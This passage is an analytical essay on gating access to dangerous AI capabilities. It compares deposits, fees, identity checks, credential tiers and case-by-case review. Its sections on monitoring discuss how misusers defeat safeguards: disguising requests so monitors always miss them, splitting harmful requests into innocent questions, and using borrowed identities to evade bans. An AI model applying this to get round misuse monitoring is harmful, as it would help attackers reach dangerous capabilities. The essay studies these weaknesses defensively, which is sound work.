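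An entry fee serves the same purpose. If each new name costs enough, cheating and then starting again under another one is unprofitable, so the community can trust newcomers from the start. The money need not be wasted, since the community can give it to charity or share it among its members. However, when players differ in wealth, a fee high enough to deter wealthier players will exclude poorer ones.

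Friedman and Resnick's alternative is the once-in-a-lifetime identifier. A trusted intermediary gives each person at most one such name for a given community, and members treat all other names with suspicion. Nobody has to learn who is behind a name. They explain the cryptography with an envelope lined with carbon paper. The applicant writes a new name on a sheet, seals it inside and signs the outside with their real name. The intermediary checks that this person has not applied before and signs the unopened envelope, and the carbon paper copies the signature onto the sheet. The applicant now has a certified name that the intermediary has never seen. In their model, these identifiers restore almost full cooperation among both rich and poor players. *Verified pseudonymity as governance technology* (Makridis, 2026) examines a similar remedy for abuse and ban evasion in online communities.

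An AI provider could combine such a name with an escalating price, which would limit the attacker in the table to one account. However, the intermediary would still have to verify that each applicant is a real person who has not applied before. An escalating price is therefore probably unworkable without any identity check, unless something else makes new accounts expensive, such as a deposit on each one.

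### How large a deposit has to be

Friedman and Resnick mention deposits only in a footnote. They prefer fees because a central authority has to decide who forfeits a deposit, and internet users often distrust such authorities. This objection has less force for an AI provider, which is already a central authority over its own service. The provider also holds the money, so it can easily keep the deposit of an anonymous user in another country, even though suing that user would be impractical.

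Let $B$ be the deposit, $q$ the probability that the provider detects misuse, and $G$ what the misuser expects to gain. The deposit deters when

$$qB > G.$$

If a provider requires a $5,000 deposit and has a 30% chance of detecting misuse and keeping the money, a misuser expects to lose $1,500. That should stop a fraudster who hopes to make $1,000. An honest user who could have earned 5% interest on the deposit loses $250 a year. If the provider also wrongly keeps 0.5% of honest users' deposits each year, that adds an average of $25, for a total of $275. A flat fee would have to exceed $1,000 to stop the same fraudster, and every honest user would pay all of it.

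The deposit's advantage shrinks as detection gets worse. The smallest deposit that deters fraud is $G/q$, and at these rates an honest user loses 5.5% of it each year. Once $q$ falls below 5.5%, the deposit costs honest users more per year than an annual fee equal to the fraudster's whole gain. At 3% detection, the provider would need a deposit of more than $33,000 from each user, which would cost an honest user about $1,800 a year. Low detection rates are quite plausible for AI, because the harm usually happens where the provider cannot see it. Paying interest on deposits would remove most of the cost to honest users, but they would still have to raise the money up front.

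Designers of markets for AI agents have made similar calculations. Gatta and colleagues model an agent whose good reputation brings it business. At every point it can carry on honestly, or take some of what customers have entrusted to it, abandon its reputation and start again. If it loses little by starting again, reputation alone may not keep it honest. A forfeitable stake raises the cost of cheating, but it can also make honest work more expensive and change how much effort an honest agent puts in. *AgentCity* (2026), a design for governing economies of agents, calculates the stake by dividing the value at risk by both the chance of detection and the share of the stake that a cheat forfeits, and recommends tripling the result for safety. One of its settings for high-risk work requires a stake of $376,259 per task. Honest agents get the money back, but the paper acknowledges that only operators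 with cheap capital, such as institutions, could sensibly take part.

### Visa bonds, a deposit gate in practice

The United States began testing a deposit for some visitors in August 2025. Lee (2026) reports in the Associated Press article *U.S. will make visa bond program permanent, affecting mostly African countries* that citizens of 50 countries who wanted a business or tourist visa had to post a bond of $5,000, $10,000 or $15,000, at the consular officer's discretion. The government returns the money if it refuses the visa or if the visitor obeys the visa's terms. Visitors who overstay forfeit the bond, which earns no interest, according to NepYork's *U.S. Visitor Visa Applicants to Face Up to $15,000 Bond*.

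Nearly 45,500 visitors from those countries overstayed in 2024. In the first ten months of the bonds, the State Department counted fewer than 50 overstays. Its final rule in the Federal Register (2026) describes bonds as an effective way to enforce compliance among the people who post them. The department made the programme permanent in August 2026, with a maximum bond of $20,000.

Much of the fall in overstays came from there being fewer visitors. Nearly half of the roughly 20,000 applicants who faced a bond chose not to pay, and the number of business and tourist visas issued to the listed countries fell by 83%. If overstays had fallen by the same proportion, there would still have been about 7,700 a year. The reported number is far lower, so the bonds probably did more than reduce the number of visitors, though people admitted late in the ten months had little time to overstay. It is unclear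 from the figures how many of those who dropped out had meant to overstay and how many could not afford the bond.

A deposit also suits border control because the government can check whether a visitor left by the agreed date. An AI provider has no similar deadline it can use to check whether a user has misused a model.

### Harm larger than the wrongdoer's wealth

A deposit can only put at risk what the user is able to lodge. Shavell called the underlying difficulty the judgement-proof problem: people cannot lose more than they have. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly as they would treat one of $30,000. In the model, a person with wealth $y$ chooses a level of care $x$ to minimise

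$$x + p(x)\min(y,h),$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability of an accident and $h$ is the harm. Society would want them to minimise $x + p(x)h$. When $y$ is smaller than $h$, they take too little care, and they may also take up activities that do more harm than good.

Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that the best minimum asset requirement is always lower than the full harm a participant could cause. A minimum can help because the poorest participants have the least to lose and take the least care. But people whose wealth falls just short of the possible harm already behave almost as they should, so excluding them prevents hardly any bad decisions and blocks many good ones. By the same reasoning, a provider should not set its deposit at the cost of the worst imaginable misuse, even if some users could afford it.

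Compulsory insurance can make users pay for the risk of causing harm that exceeds their own wealth. In Shavell's example, a person with $100,000 has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, their expected payment is $1,000. If the law makes them buy $500,000 of cover, they pay a premium of $5,000, which is closer to the $10,000 of expected harm. The insurer will also reward precautions if it can observe them. If it cannot, insured people have less reason to be careful than they would without insurance. A security firm might do well under such a rule, since it could show an insurer its contracts and test procedures.

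All of this concerns carelessness. Shavell's injurers would prefer that no accident happened, whereas a terrorist wants the harm. Shavell points to criminal penalties, notably prison, for people who would not be deterred by losing their assets. A provider cannot help prosecute an anonymous depositor, and one reason Redwood gives for checking passports is that it makes prosecution possible.

### Attackers with money

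Friedman and Resnick's model shows why differences in wealth undermine a fee. Players in their example stay for ten rounds on average, so a poor player who always cooperates can expect 10 points and will not pay a fee worth more than that to them. A rich player who cheats gains 1 extra point, so a fee must be worth at least 1 point to the rich to deter cheating. Because rich players care one hundredth as much about money, the same fee is worth at least 100 points to the poor. Any fee that deters rich cheats therefore also drives out honest poor players. An intelligence service is an extreme version of the rich player, and no commercial price will deter it.

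Defenders of pricing can reply that most attackers are not intelligence services. Redwood points out that thousands of people already hack for a living, so the danger of AI in cybercrime is mainly that it makes their labour cheaper. A higher price counteracts that, and the provider does not have to identify anyone. A gang that sends 100,000 phishing messages for a small return on each will stop when the cost per message exceeds the return. This argument is weaker in biology, where a few hundred requests might be enough for a catastrophe and the attacker may not care about profit.

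Even for hacking, competition from open-weight models limits what a provider can usefully charge. Epoch AI found that an open-weight model could turn a public Firefox fix into a working attack for about $1,000, which sets a rough price ceiling for that task. If a closed model costs more and does the job no better, a criminal will use the open one, and the fee will fall mostly on legitimate customers.

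### When a fine becomes permission

A price may also weaken people's own restraint. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied late pickups at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres began fining parents 10 shekels (about $2.70) for arriving at least ten minutes late. Late pickups at those centres rose from an average of 8 a week per centre to about 16 while the fine was in force. They stayed high after the fine ended after week 16, averaging almost 19 in the last four weeks. The other four centres averaged around 8 to 10 throughout.

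Gneezy and Rustichini think the fine gave parents new information. Before it, a parent who was often late might have feared some unspecified consequence, such as losing the child's place. Afterwards, parents had reason to believe that 10 shekels was the worst that would happen. *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) followed individual families and found the same effect, with the largest increase among those who had often been late before. Similarly, a researcher who avoids dubious AI requests while the rules are vague might see a surcharge and conclude that the provider is willing to sell the answers.

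That result depends on the design of the fine. Gneezy and Rustichini expected a very large fine to stop lateness. *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) describes a French town, Asnières-sur-Seine, where fines worked. From January 2013, its 32 after-school centres charged late parents according to their income and the length of the delay, and could exclude the child as a last resort. The town had consulted parents first, and justified the fines by pointing to the trouble lateness caused staff. Late pickups fell by about 40%, from an average of 159 a month to 96. There was no comparison group, and several features changed together, so it is impossible to say which mattered. Still, the possibility of exclusion fits Gneezy and Rustichini's explanation, because parents in Asnières could not assume that the fine was the worst outcome. An AI surcharge would be less likely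 to look like permission if the provider also banned people for misuse, as Redwood proposes.

### A provider that earns from risky use

A provider that charges more for risky requests makes money from them, which gives it a reason to tolerate them. The clearest example is Meta's "penalty bids" for advertisers, developed in 2024 and described in internal documents that Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters reported on. Advertisers compete for space in an auction, and software estimates the chance that each one is a fraudster. Meta banned an advertiser only if that estimate was at least 95%. Likely fraudsters below that threshold could still advertise, but had to pay more to win.

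Meta projected internally that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Its spokesman Andy Stone later called the estimate "rough and overly-inclusive". According to a document from February 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of total revenue. Stone said this was not a hard limit.

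The penalty bids may still have worked. Stone said tests in the following months showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue, so Meta apparently did not profit overall. But Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* warns against celebrating the drop in reports, since Meta staff said the company was failing to act on tens of thousands of valid reports. The 95% threshold is a bigger worry, because a company that can charge suspected scammers extra has less reason to ban them.

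A provider could avoid this conflict by giving the surcharge away or spending it only on monitoring, as Redwood suggests. Deposits create the opposite temptation, because a provider that keeps forfeited deposits earns money by accusing its users. This could push the rate of wrongful forfeiture well above the 0.5% assumed earlier. Sending the forfeited money to a third party would remove that incentive, and letting an outsider rule on disputed cases would further protect honest users.

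### What happened when a $200 fee disappeared

Fees and checks usually change together, which makes it hard to isolate the fee's effect. A recent change in American gun law removed a fee but kept the checks. Until the end of 2025, a private buyer of a silencer had to pay a federal tax of $200, register the device and wait for the government's approval. On 1 January 2026 the tax fell to zero. Pew Pew Tactical's *ATF eForms Go Dark Ahead of $0 Tax Stamp Deadline* reported that applicants still had to supply photographs and fingerprints and notify the local police.

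GunsAmerica's *Silencer Form 4s Exploded After the Tax Hit $0* reports official figures for silencer applications. Applications to transfer a silencer, mostly from shops to private buyers, averaged 60,972 a month in 2025, then reached 240,321 in January 2026 and 147,313 in February. Applications to make one's own silencer, which also used to cost $200, never passed 300 a month in 2025 but reached 13,248 in January 2026.

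The January peak overstates the lasting effect. Gun shops had held back applications until the tax ended, according to AmmoLand News' *150,000 NFA Applications Submitted On the First Day of the New Year* (2026). However, American Rifleman's *150,000 NFA Applications Filed On Day 1* (2026) notes that dozens of manufacturers and retailers had offered to cover the tax in late 2025, so some buyers had already stopped paying it. February, at about 2.4 times the 2025 average, is probably a better guide, though two months are too few to establish a new level.

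The fee had evidently deterred many people who were willing to be fingerprinted and registered. This is evidence about the fee's effect on demand, but not on harm, because the figures only count applications. They do not show whether the extra buyers were more or less dangerous than those who had been willing to pay $200.

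## The case for checking identity against published criteria

Escalating prices and bans both fail when an attacker can easily open new accounts. A provider that knows who its users are has a much better chance of keeping a banned person out, because a legal identity is harder to change than an email address.

One of OpenAI's bans failed in this way before a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. The company had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 and had a system meant to spot banned users who came back. But O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told the Canadian government that the company discovered a second account only after the attacker's name became public. The case did not involve a restricted capability, but the difficulty is the same, because OpenAI could match the account to the attacker only once it had a name.

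A verified name also gives the police someone to look for. Redwood Research proposes that when a provider catches someone seeking help with bioterrorism, it should refer them to the FBI, consider suing them for breach of contract, and check later applicants for links to banned people.

Another advantage of published criteria is that any applicant who meets them gets access, even if the reviewer has never heard of their employer or finds their research dull. OpenAI's preference for certain topics, which left other academics waiting for GPT-3, would play no part in the decision. The provider can also answer a virologist's question and refuse the same question from someone who hasn't shown that they meet the criteria, for a reason it announced beforehand.

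### Matching answers to credentials

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives an example of a dual-use question: "What features of viral surface proteins are recognized by human antibodies?" A vaccine researcher may need the answer, and so may someone who wants to make a virus that antibodies don't recognize. An attacker can split a request that a model would refuse, such as how to modify a virus to avoid the immune system, into ordinary questions like this one.

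Wybitul's system refuses questions about sensitive material by default and lets users unlock them by category. The provider, with help from experts, sorts the material by subject and risk, then decides what a user must prove to see each category. In Wybitul's biology example, anyone can get basic knowledge, protocols for the gene-editing method CRISPR require an identity check, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate.

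After that, the process is mostly automatic. A classifier assigns each answer to a category while the model is producing it, and the system checks whether the user has the right credential. If not, the system refuses and names the credential required. If the classifier's confidence is low, the system can let the model finish but keep a fuller record and review the answer before sending it.

Sorting the material may be the hardest part. Existing biosafety rules mostly classify whole organisms, so experts would have to divide work on a dangerous pathogen into smaller pieces, such as obtaining it, growing it, purifying it and running the equipment, and then judge how often each piece serves harmless and harmful ends. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly lists the precursors of chemical weapons as well as the weapons themselves. Wybitul concedes that for some dangerous knowledge, every piece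 may be essential to harmless research.

Wybitul puts the one-time cost of a commercial identity check at under $2 per user. If the provider asks for credentials only where it would otherwise refuse, legitimate users lose nothing, since they can still accept the refusal. They are worse off if it also asks for credentials on questions it used to answer freely.

To estimate that burden, Wybitul searched the topics of a million Claude conversations for words connected with pathogens and found them in 0.85%. The search terms included broad ones such as "neuro" and "cell", so the true share is probably lower. For comparison, a leading safeguard classifier wrongly refused about 0.5% of queries. An average over all users doesn't show how much of the burden falls on biologists, which was also true of Fable 5's safeguards. But biologists would have to prove their credentials only once, whereas an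 overcautious classifier interrupts them every day.

Wybitul also suggested confining each sensitive subject to its own module of the network. An attacker who kept the module off to avoid detection would lose the knowledge stored in it. This was only a theory in 2025, but Roland and colleagues have since tested a related design.

The system is less automatic for researchers in countries that do not issue the required certificate. Wybitul would have providers approve them manually until there is a local equivalent, so their access would depend on the provider's judgement instead of an identity check.

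### Institutions that vouch for their researchers

*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) covers specialised tools that design proteins or predict their structure. Nobody can reliably tell from a new protein sequence whether the protein would be dangerous, and comparison with known pathogens misses designs that resemble nothing in nature. The paper therefore proposes checking the user as well as the output, with rules modelled on banks' anti-money-laundering rules.

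A researcher applies to their own institution, which checks who they are, what their job is and whether the proposed use is legitimate. The company or laboratory that hosts the tool keeps a list of institutions whose checks it accepts. The rules exclude some people, including anyone on the US government's sanctions and terrorism lists and anyone convicted under biological weapons laws. An independent researcher needs an institution to sponsor them and take responsibility for their conduct. Feldman and colleagues also treat failure to find a sponsor as a warning sign.

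Once the researcher has access, the host screens the tool's output for similarity to known pathogens and for hazardous functions, and compares any match with the researcher's declared purpose. Developing an influenza vaccine will produce sequences that resemble viral proteins, so a reviewer lets that work continue, but someone who said they were studying mitochondrial genomes would have to explain the same output.

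The host also watches behaviour over months, since each step of a harmful project may look harmless on its own. Repeated flags or work that drifts from the declared purpose trigger a review, and only a person can decide to suspend access.

The main penalty is loss of access, and Feldman and colleagues want hosts to share lists of banned users so that they cannot move to a competitor. An institution that keeps vouching for people who misuse the tools could lose access for all its staff. This risk gives institutions a strong reason to check carefully, but it may also lead a cautious university to refuse to sponsor anyone unusual.

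American laboratories already work under a similar division of labour. Federal law defines which dangerous pathogens and toxins are "select agents" and who may never handle them. Laboratories register with the government, appoint a responsible official and control daily access. The Justice Department assesses whether individuals pose a security risk.

Feldman and colleagues' proposal is only partly an identity gate. The exclusion lists are fixed, but each host decides which institutions to trust, perhaps because they have a biosafety committee or a good record, and each institution uses its own discretion about its staff. A researcher at a trusted university could predict the outcome fairly well, but a new biotechnology company could not, because each host sets its own criteria for trust.

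### Four levels of risk for biology tools

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) comes closer to a published list. Carter and Butchello wrote it for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers. The framework bases the checks on how dangerous the tool is and how much of it the user gets. Above the lowest risk level, people who use a tool through an API face only the checks that apply to downloads one risk level lower, because the host can supervise their use.

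| Risk level | Example of a tool | To download the full model | To use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | No checks | No checks |
| 2, low | General model trained on many organisms, not validated in the laboratory | Identifiable, legitimate user | No checks |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of a gene-therapy virus that evade existing immunity | The same, with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate user |
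| 4, high | Trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new experiments | The same, with a specific project that needs the tool | The same, with a reason to use the tool |

To establish that a user is identifiable and legitimate, the host checks an email address or phone number and looks for a link to a relevant institution or group. If the user also needs a reason for access, the host confirms their identity by a call or a government ID. It then looks for evidence that they belong to the scientific community, such as publications, conference appearances or an employer with a relevant mission. If access is for a specific project, the host examines the plans and may ask for grant documents or contact a colleague who knows about the work.

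These checks are milder than those some biotechnology companies already make. Companies that sell synthetic DNA often ask for a biosafety officer's signed approval when an order resembles part of a pathogen or toxin. Carter and Butchello ask for less because a computer model supplies only a design, not physical material.

Several checks also allow a "reasonable explanation" when the usual evidence is missing, and Carter and Butchello accept that decisions will ultimately rest on the good faith of whoever makes them. This approach reflects their interviews with six developers and funders who had tried or considered such controls, and then with 15 other experts. Several interviewees warned that the usual signs of legitimacy favour established, wealthy institutions and asked for flexibility, and one wanted a human involved in the decision. Flexibility lets in some people whom a checklist would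 wrongly refuse, but it gives up some of the predictability that makes a checklist attractive.

Interviewees also objected that many biology tools come from small academic groups with nobody to do the checks. Many interviewees thought a simple registration would reduce risk without burdening users much, but even that is hard to keep up in a laboratory with little money or high staff turnover. Smaller organisations also mentioned legal fees and the cost of hosting a model. People at US national laboratories, by contrast, were confident that they had the staff and computers they needed.

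A $2 identity service does not solve this, because the expensive work is reading project plans and deciding whether an unfamiliar institute is genuine. Carter and Butchello suggest shared platforms that host many tools and check users for all of them. A funder that already knows its scientists could run one cheaply, but an independent platform would be expensive to build and maintain. If an American government laboratory ran the platform, some foreign scientists might struggle to take part.

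All three designs let the tools' providers set most of the criteria. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes that an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, set them instead. This body would rate each system on its capability, its autonomy, its field of use, and its declared purpose and safety record, and the highest rating would determine the conditions of access. This would prevent companies from relaxing their criteria to win customers, but it would take longer to set up than anything a provider can do alone.

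### Catching one request in twenty

An identity gate need not recognise every dangerous applicant at the start, provided that it can catch them later and keep them out. Redwood calculated how well this could work in biology. Suppose a catastrophe requires 100 requests to the model, and the provider's monitoring has a 5% chance of catching each one. The probability that it catches the attacker at least once is

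$$1-0.95^{100}\approx 0.994,$$

or 99.4%. Honest users would hardly notice the monitoring. In Redwood's example, the software sends 0.1% of requests to a human auditor, so a virologist who sends 1,000 requests can expect a stranger to read about one of them.

The identity check matters because the result depends on the first ban being final. Over 100 requests, the provider catches the attacker five times on average. If new accounts are free and anonymous, the attacker opens another one after each ban and carries on.

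Even a 99.4% chance of stopping each attacker may not be enough if many people try. Among 200 such attackers, about one would finish on average, and the chance that at least one does is roughly 70%. Redwood raises this problem and relies on its limit of three open FBI investigations to address it. That limit would work if attackers came one after another, but less well if dozens started in the same week.

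The figure of 100 requests is also a guess. In January 2024, Redwood thought that serious help would take at least hundreds of requests, but acknowledged that a few very good answers might be enough. The same monitoring catches 79% of attackers who make 30 requests, but only 40% of those who make ten. Models now give much better answers than in 2024, so the smaller request counts have become more plausible.

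### When one disguise works every time

The weakest assumption is that each request gives the monitors an independent chance to catch the attacker. Suppose the attacker finds a phrasing that the monitors always mistake for vaccine research. If the first request gets past them, the next 99 probably will too.

In an invented case, 100 of 200 attackers have a disguise that always works, and the provider catches each request from the other 100 with probability 10%. The average detection rate is still 5% per request. The provider catches nearly everyone without the disguise, but all 100 attackers with it succeed, compared with one of the 200 if every request had the same 5% chance of being caught.

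This is a general result. If $q$ is the chance of catching a given attacker's request and it varies from one attacker to another, then the share who get through $n$ requests is

$$E\big[(1-q)^n\big] \ge (1-E[q])^n.$$

Redwood's calculation uses the right-hand side, which is the most favourable case for a given average. A provider therefore needs to know how well its monitoring catches the best-disguised attackers, and it cannot learn this from an average over all requests.

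Redwood recognised that its plan fails if someone can consistently fool all the monitors. It suggested using several different models as monitors and hiding or rewording random parts of each conversation before the monitors read it, so that a disguise that works once may fail the next time. It would also have teams of biologists and AI experts attack the system before launch. The system would pass only if every team that made about 50 varied requests was very likely to be caught. Redwood hoped that real attackers, unlike these teams, would be banned before they had time to experiment.

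That hope is weaker now that open-weight models are so capable. Redwood would let its test teams build a copy of the system from such models and practise on it, and a real attacker can do the same without passing an identity check. Redwood's other suggestion, auditing some requests at random, is harder to evade. If auditors read a random 1% of requests, they have a 63% chance of reading at least one of an attacker's 100, however well disguised those requests are. They would still have to recognise it as dangerous, which could be difficult if the attacker has split the project into the sort of ordinary questions that Wybitul describes.

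### Identity and intent

A passport proves who someone is but is little evidence of what they plan to do. A biosafety certificate is better evidence because it shows a likely reason for asking about viruses, but the holder could still have a bad one. In June 2025, OpenAI's staff read material from the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account and did not find credible, imminent plans for violence. Knowing the attacker's name would not have changed what was in the conversations.

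Identity checks can reduce harm without revealing intent. In the scenario Redwood worries about most, a small group without much expertise wants to make a biological weapon and would get stuck without help. Its members are unlikely to have a biosafety certificate. A trained virologist who turned to terrorism could get one, but would gain less from the model because they already know more. Wybitul's gate therefore tends to exclude the people who would gain most from a model's help.

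The threat of prosecution should also deter people who want to stay free, but it can do little to deter someone who does not expect to survive. The Tumbler Ridge attacker, for example, killed eight people and then herself, according to paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026).

Insiders are harder to deal with. Feldman and colleagues admit that a scientist with a genuine post could use a tool for proper research while slowly collecting what they need to do harm, and that monitoring might miss it. They also expect that well-funded states could set up front institutions. Their proposal is meant mainly to deter people acting alone and to leave a trail for investigators. Identity checks are much better suited to this more modest aim than to keeping every dangerous person out.

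### Borrowed identities

The person who passes the check may not be the person who uses the account. Resellers already advertise Claude accounts verified in other people's names, as Antipov (2026), in *Паспортный контроль Claude породил странный бизнес*, reported. Each extra identity gives an attacker another chance after a ban, which quickly weakens Redwood's result:

| Identities the attacker can use | Chance of finishing 100 requests |
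|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% |
| 2 | 4% |
| 3 | 12% |
| 5 | 44% |
| 10 | 97% |

The calculation keeps Redwood's 5% detection rate and assumes the attacker loses one identity each time the provider catches them. An identity check can therefore still work fairly well against an attacker who borrows a second passport, but not against one who can keep getting more passports cheaply.

A provider can make it riskier for people to lend their credentials by requiring ones that are valuable to their owners. A stranger might rent out a passport for a modest sum, but a virologist who lent out a biosafety certificate would risk their career. Requiring an institution such as a university to vouch for the user adds a second obstacle, because the institution would also have to be fooled or complicit. Both safeguards apply mainly to the higher levels of access. Where only an identity check is required, the provider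 has to rely on signs that someone else is using the account, such as a login from an unexpected country.

### Stored passports and named questions

Identity checks create a new danger because somebody has to handle the documents. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, Persona checks the photo IDs and selfies that Claude users submit. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports that the data can include a template of the user's face. Anthropic promises to use the information only to confirm who people are. But a passport also shows nationality, and Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) reports that some users say Anthropic blocked them after they showed Russian passports.

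Companies that collect such documents have often failed to protect them. Security Affairs' *88 ID Verification Breaches Show the Cost of Collecting Identity Data* describes a report that counted 88 incidents. In 41 of them, the leaked material included ID scans, selfies, fingerprints or other biometric data, which victims cannot change as they would a password. In one case, the messaging platform Discord said that photos of about 70,000 users' government IDs might have been exposed. Krebs on Security reported in September 2026 that criminals were selling images of driver's licences, which they claimed to have been stealing from an identity-verification company for over a year. Such images could also help people pass weaker identity checks elsewhere.

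The best-known incident at Persona seems to have been less serious. Gioino (2026) reported in Fortune that researchers had found nearly 2,500 of its files publicly accessible. Persona, which also checks ages for OpenAI, replied that the files came from an isolated test system and contained no personal data, according to an update to Malwarebytes' *Age verification vendor Persona left frontend exposed, researchers say* (2026).

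Much of this risk comes from keeping documents after the check is over. Biometric Update, a trade publication, noted after the Discord breach that no age-verification law anywhere required companies to store ID documents or facial photos. An AI provider has a stronger reason to keep some information, because it must recognise banned people who return and tell the police whom to look for. A name and document number would usually be enough for both purposes, so the provider could delete the scan and the selfie. If it wanted only to enforce bans, it could use the once-in-a-lifetime identifiers that Friedman and Resnick proposed. The intermediary would know who had applied, but neither it nor the provider could tell which person held a given identifier, so the provider would have no name to give the police.

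Even if the provider deletes the scans, it can still connect a named person to everything they ask, which is a separate privacy problem. One of Carter and Butchello's interviewees said some scientists might not want to identify themselves, for fear that their research interests would make them targets of funding cuts or intimidation. Wybitul acknowledges the risk of surveillance and recommends logging tools that protect privacy.

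*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) describes monitoring that could be less intrusive because it looks for unusual patterns, such as a sudden increase in downloads or a researcher copying data shortly before leaving a job, without reading the content. Nobody yet has good records of normal behaviour to compare with, so false alarms are likely. Such monitoring would also miss a patient attacker who asks dangerous questions at an ordinary pace. A person or a program would have to read the questions to catch that attacker, and Redwood advises telling users plainly that what they send to powerful models is not private.

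## The case for case-by-case approval

Anyone can read a published list of criteria, including people who plan to fake their way through it. To get Anthropic's Red Team Access, a small security firm needs, among other things, a business registration at least a year old and two certified testers. An intelligence service could set up a firm with both, and Anthropic would have to admit it if the list were the whole test. A reviewer might ask why the firm's only client was registered in the same week as the firm, a coincidence that a list written beforehand probably wouldn't cover.

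Some criminals have real credentials. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a hacker who broke into companies, extorted them, and claimed to have collected genuine bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the victims. Companies pay bug bounties to outsiders who report flaws in their software. A checklist for approving security researchers might well include a record of bounties as evidence of good faith.

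Discretion isn't useful for every condition, though. Anthropic makes organisations in its security programme replace their API keys at least every seven days. It can safely publish this rule because an applicant who complies becomes harder to rob. An old business registration is only evidence that the applicant is probably genuine, and it becomes weaker evidence once attackers know to produce it. A provider therefore has good reason to publish its security requirements in full while staying flexible about what counts as proof of honesty.

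Flexible review gives less protection against someone who can keep trying. If a dishonest applicant has a 20% chance of persuading a reviewer, and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 67%. The applicant may also learn from each refusal what reviewers want. Anthropic lets people reapply after seven days, so its reviewers need to see earlier applications and recognise the same person under a new company name.

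### Giving defenders a head start

A reviewer can also consider how much an applicant's work protects other people. Let $b$ be the benefit of access to everyone, including the applicant, and let $ph$ again be the expected harm, here the chance of misuse times its cost. Access is worthwhile when

$$b > ph.$$

An identity check mainly concerns $p$. A fee measures only the part of $b$ that the applicant can turn into money.

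Suppose two people each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $100 million of harm, so the expected harm $ph$ is $10,000 for each. One is a hobbyist who wants to test a personal website and would gain $500. The other is an unpaid volunteer who maintains free software that runs on millions of servers. Fixing one flaw in it could save strangers $1 million. Both have a valid passport and a clean record, so an identity check treats them alike. A $10,000 fee would probably keep out both. A reviewer can consider the benefits to other people, and so can admit the volunteer and refuse the hobbyist.

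Someone who knows the field would choose whom to admit better than a fixed rule would. If a provider admitted anyone whose software had been downloaded a million times, for example, applicants could inflate their download counts with a simple script, and the rule would exclude the developer of an obscure program that runs in most hospital equipment.

The policy of favouring such people is called differential access. Withholding a hacking capability from everyone does not keep it from attackers for long, because they can wait for an open-weight model, steal a closed one or, if they work for a state, build their own. Supporters of differential access therefore want the developer to give defenders the capability before others, and to be more selective about which defenders get it as the capability becomes more dangerous.

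Deciding which defenders should get access means asking how many other people depend on a defender, and whether the defender can use the model well and keep it secure. The answers often conflict. A small water company may be vital to a town but have no security staff. If it received a powerful hacking model, the company might make little use of it and let a thief into the account. It would be better off if a trusted security firm or a government agency ran the tests and gave it the results. Neither a fee nor an identity check would lead a provider to suggest this arrangement.

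### Why Anthropic chose its Glasswing partners

Project Glasswing follows the same argument. When Anthropic began the project, it expected abilities like those of Claude Mythos Preview to spread soon, possibly to people not committed to using them safely.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains why the company chose about 150 more partners in June. A successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and Anthropic estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Many maintain software that other organisations and governments rely on. Anthropic also wanted to include industries that the original group had largely missed, such as power, water and healthcare, and it took organisations from more than 15 countries. It expected many other companies to have equally capable models within 6 to 12 months and thought those companies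 might release them without safeguards against misuse.

By then the original partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. A flaw is still dangerous until someone fixes it, and Anthropic said that checking, reporting and patching the flaws had become the bottleneck. This is an argument for choosing partners by hand, because organisations that maintain the code can repair what they find, while another team that only finds flaws adds to the backlog.

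However, choosing partners by hand does not scale. Glasswing has about 200 partners, but Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced security tools.

### Rules, standards and the number of applicants

Lawyers have long argued over when to write a detailed rule and when to leave a decision to someone's judgement. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) treated the choice as a question of cost. A rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, sets out in advance what people may do. A standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, leaves a court to decide afterwards. Rules usually cost more to write, but standards cost more to apply, both for the court and for people who have to guess what it will decide.

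An access reviewer decides before any misuse has happened, but the same trade-off applies, because the provider can settle what counts as good evidence either before applications arrive or as it reads them. Let a rule cost $F_R$ to write and $v_R$ to apply to each applicant, and let a standard cost $F_S$ and $v_S$. With $n$ applicants, the standard is cheaper when

$$n < \frac{F_R - F_S}{v_S - v_R}.$$

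Suppose detailed criteria cost $400,000 for experts and lawyers to write and test, after which a clerk can check each application for $20. A short statement of principles costs $20,000, but each application then takes a specialist a day, at $1,000. On these figures, which are guesses, the statement of principles is cheaper for fewer than about 388 applicants.

| Applicants | Cost with detailed criteria | Cost with case-by-case review |
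|---|---|---|
| 50 | $401,000 | $70,000 |
| 388 | about $408,000 | about $408,000 |
| 50,000 | $1.4 million | $50 million |

Writing a complete rulebook for a tier with only 50 applicants, such as one for people who test flight software and power grids, would waste money. But case-by-case review is too expensive and too slow for a tier with 50,000. Twenty specialists who each handled one application per working day would need more than 11 years to review them all, and defenders have only months before open-weight models catch up.

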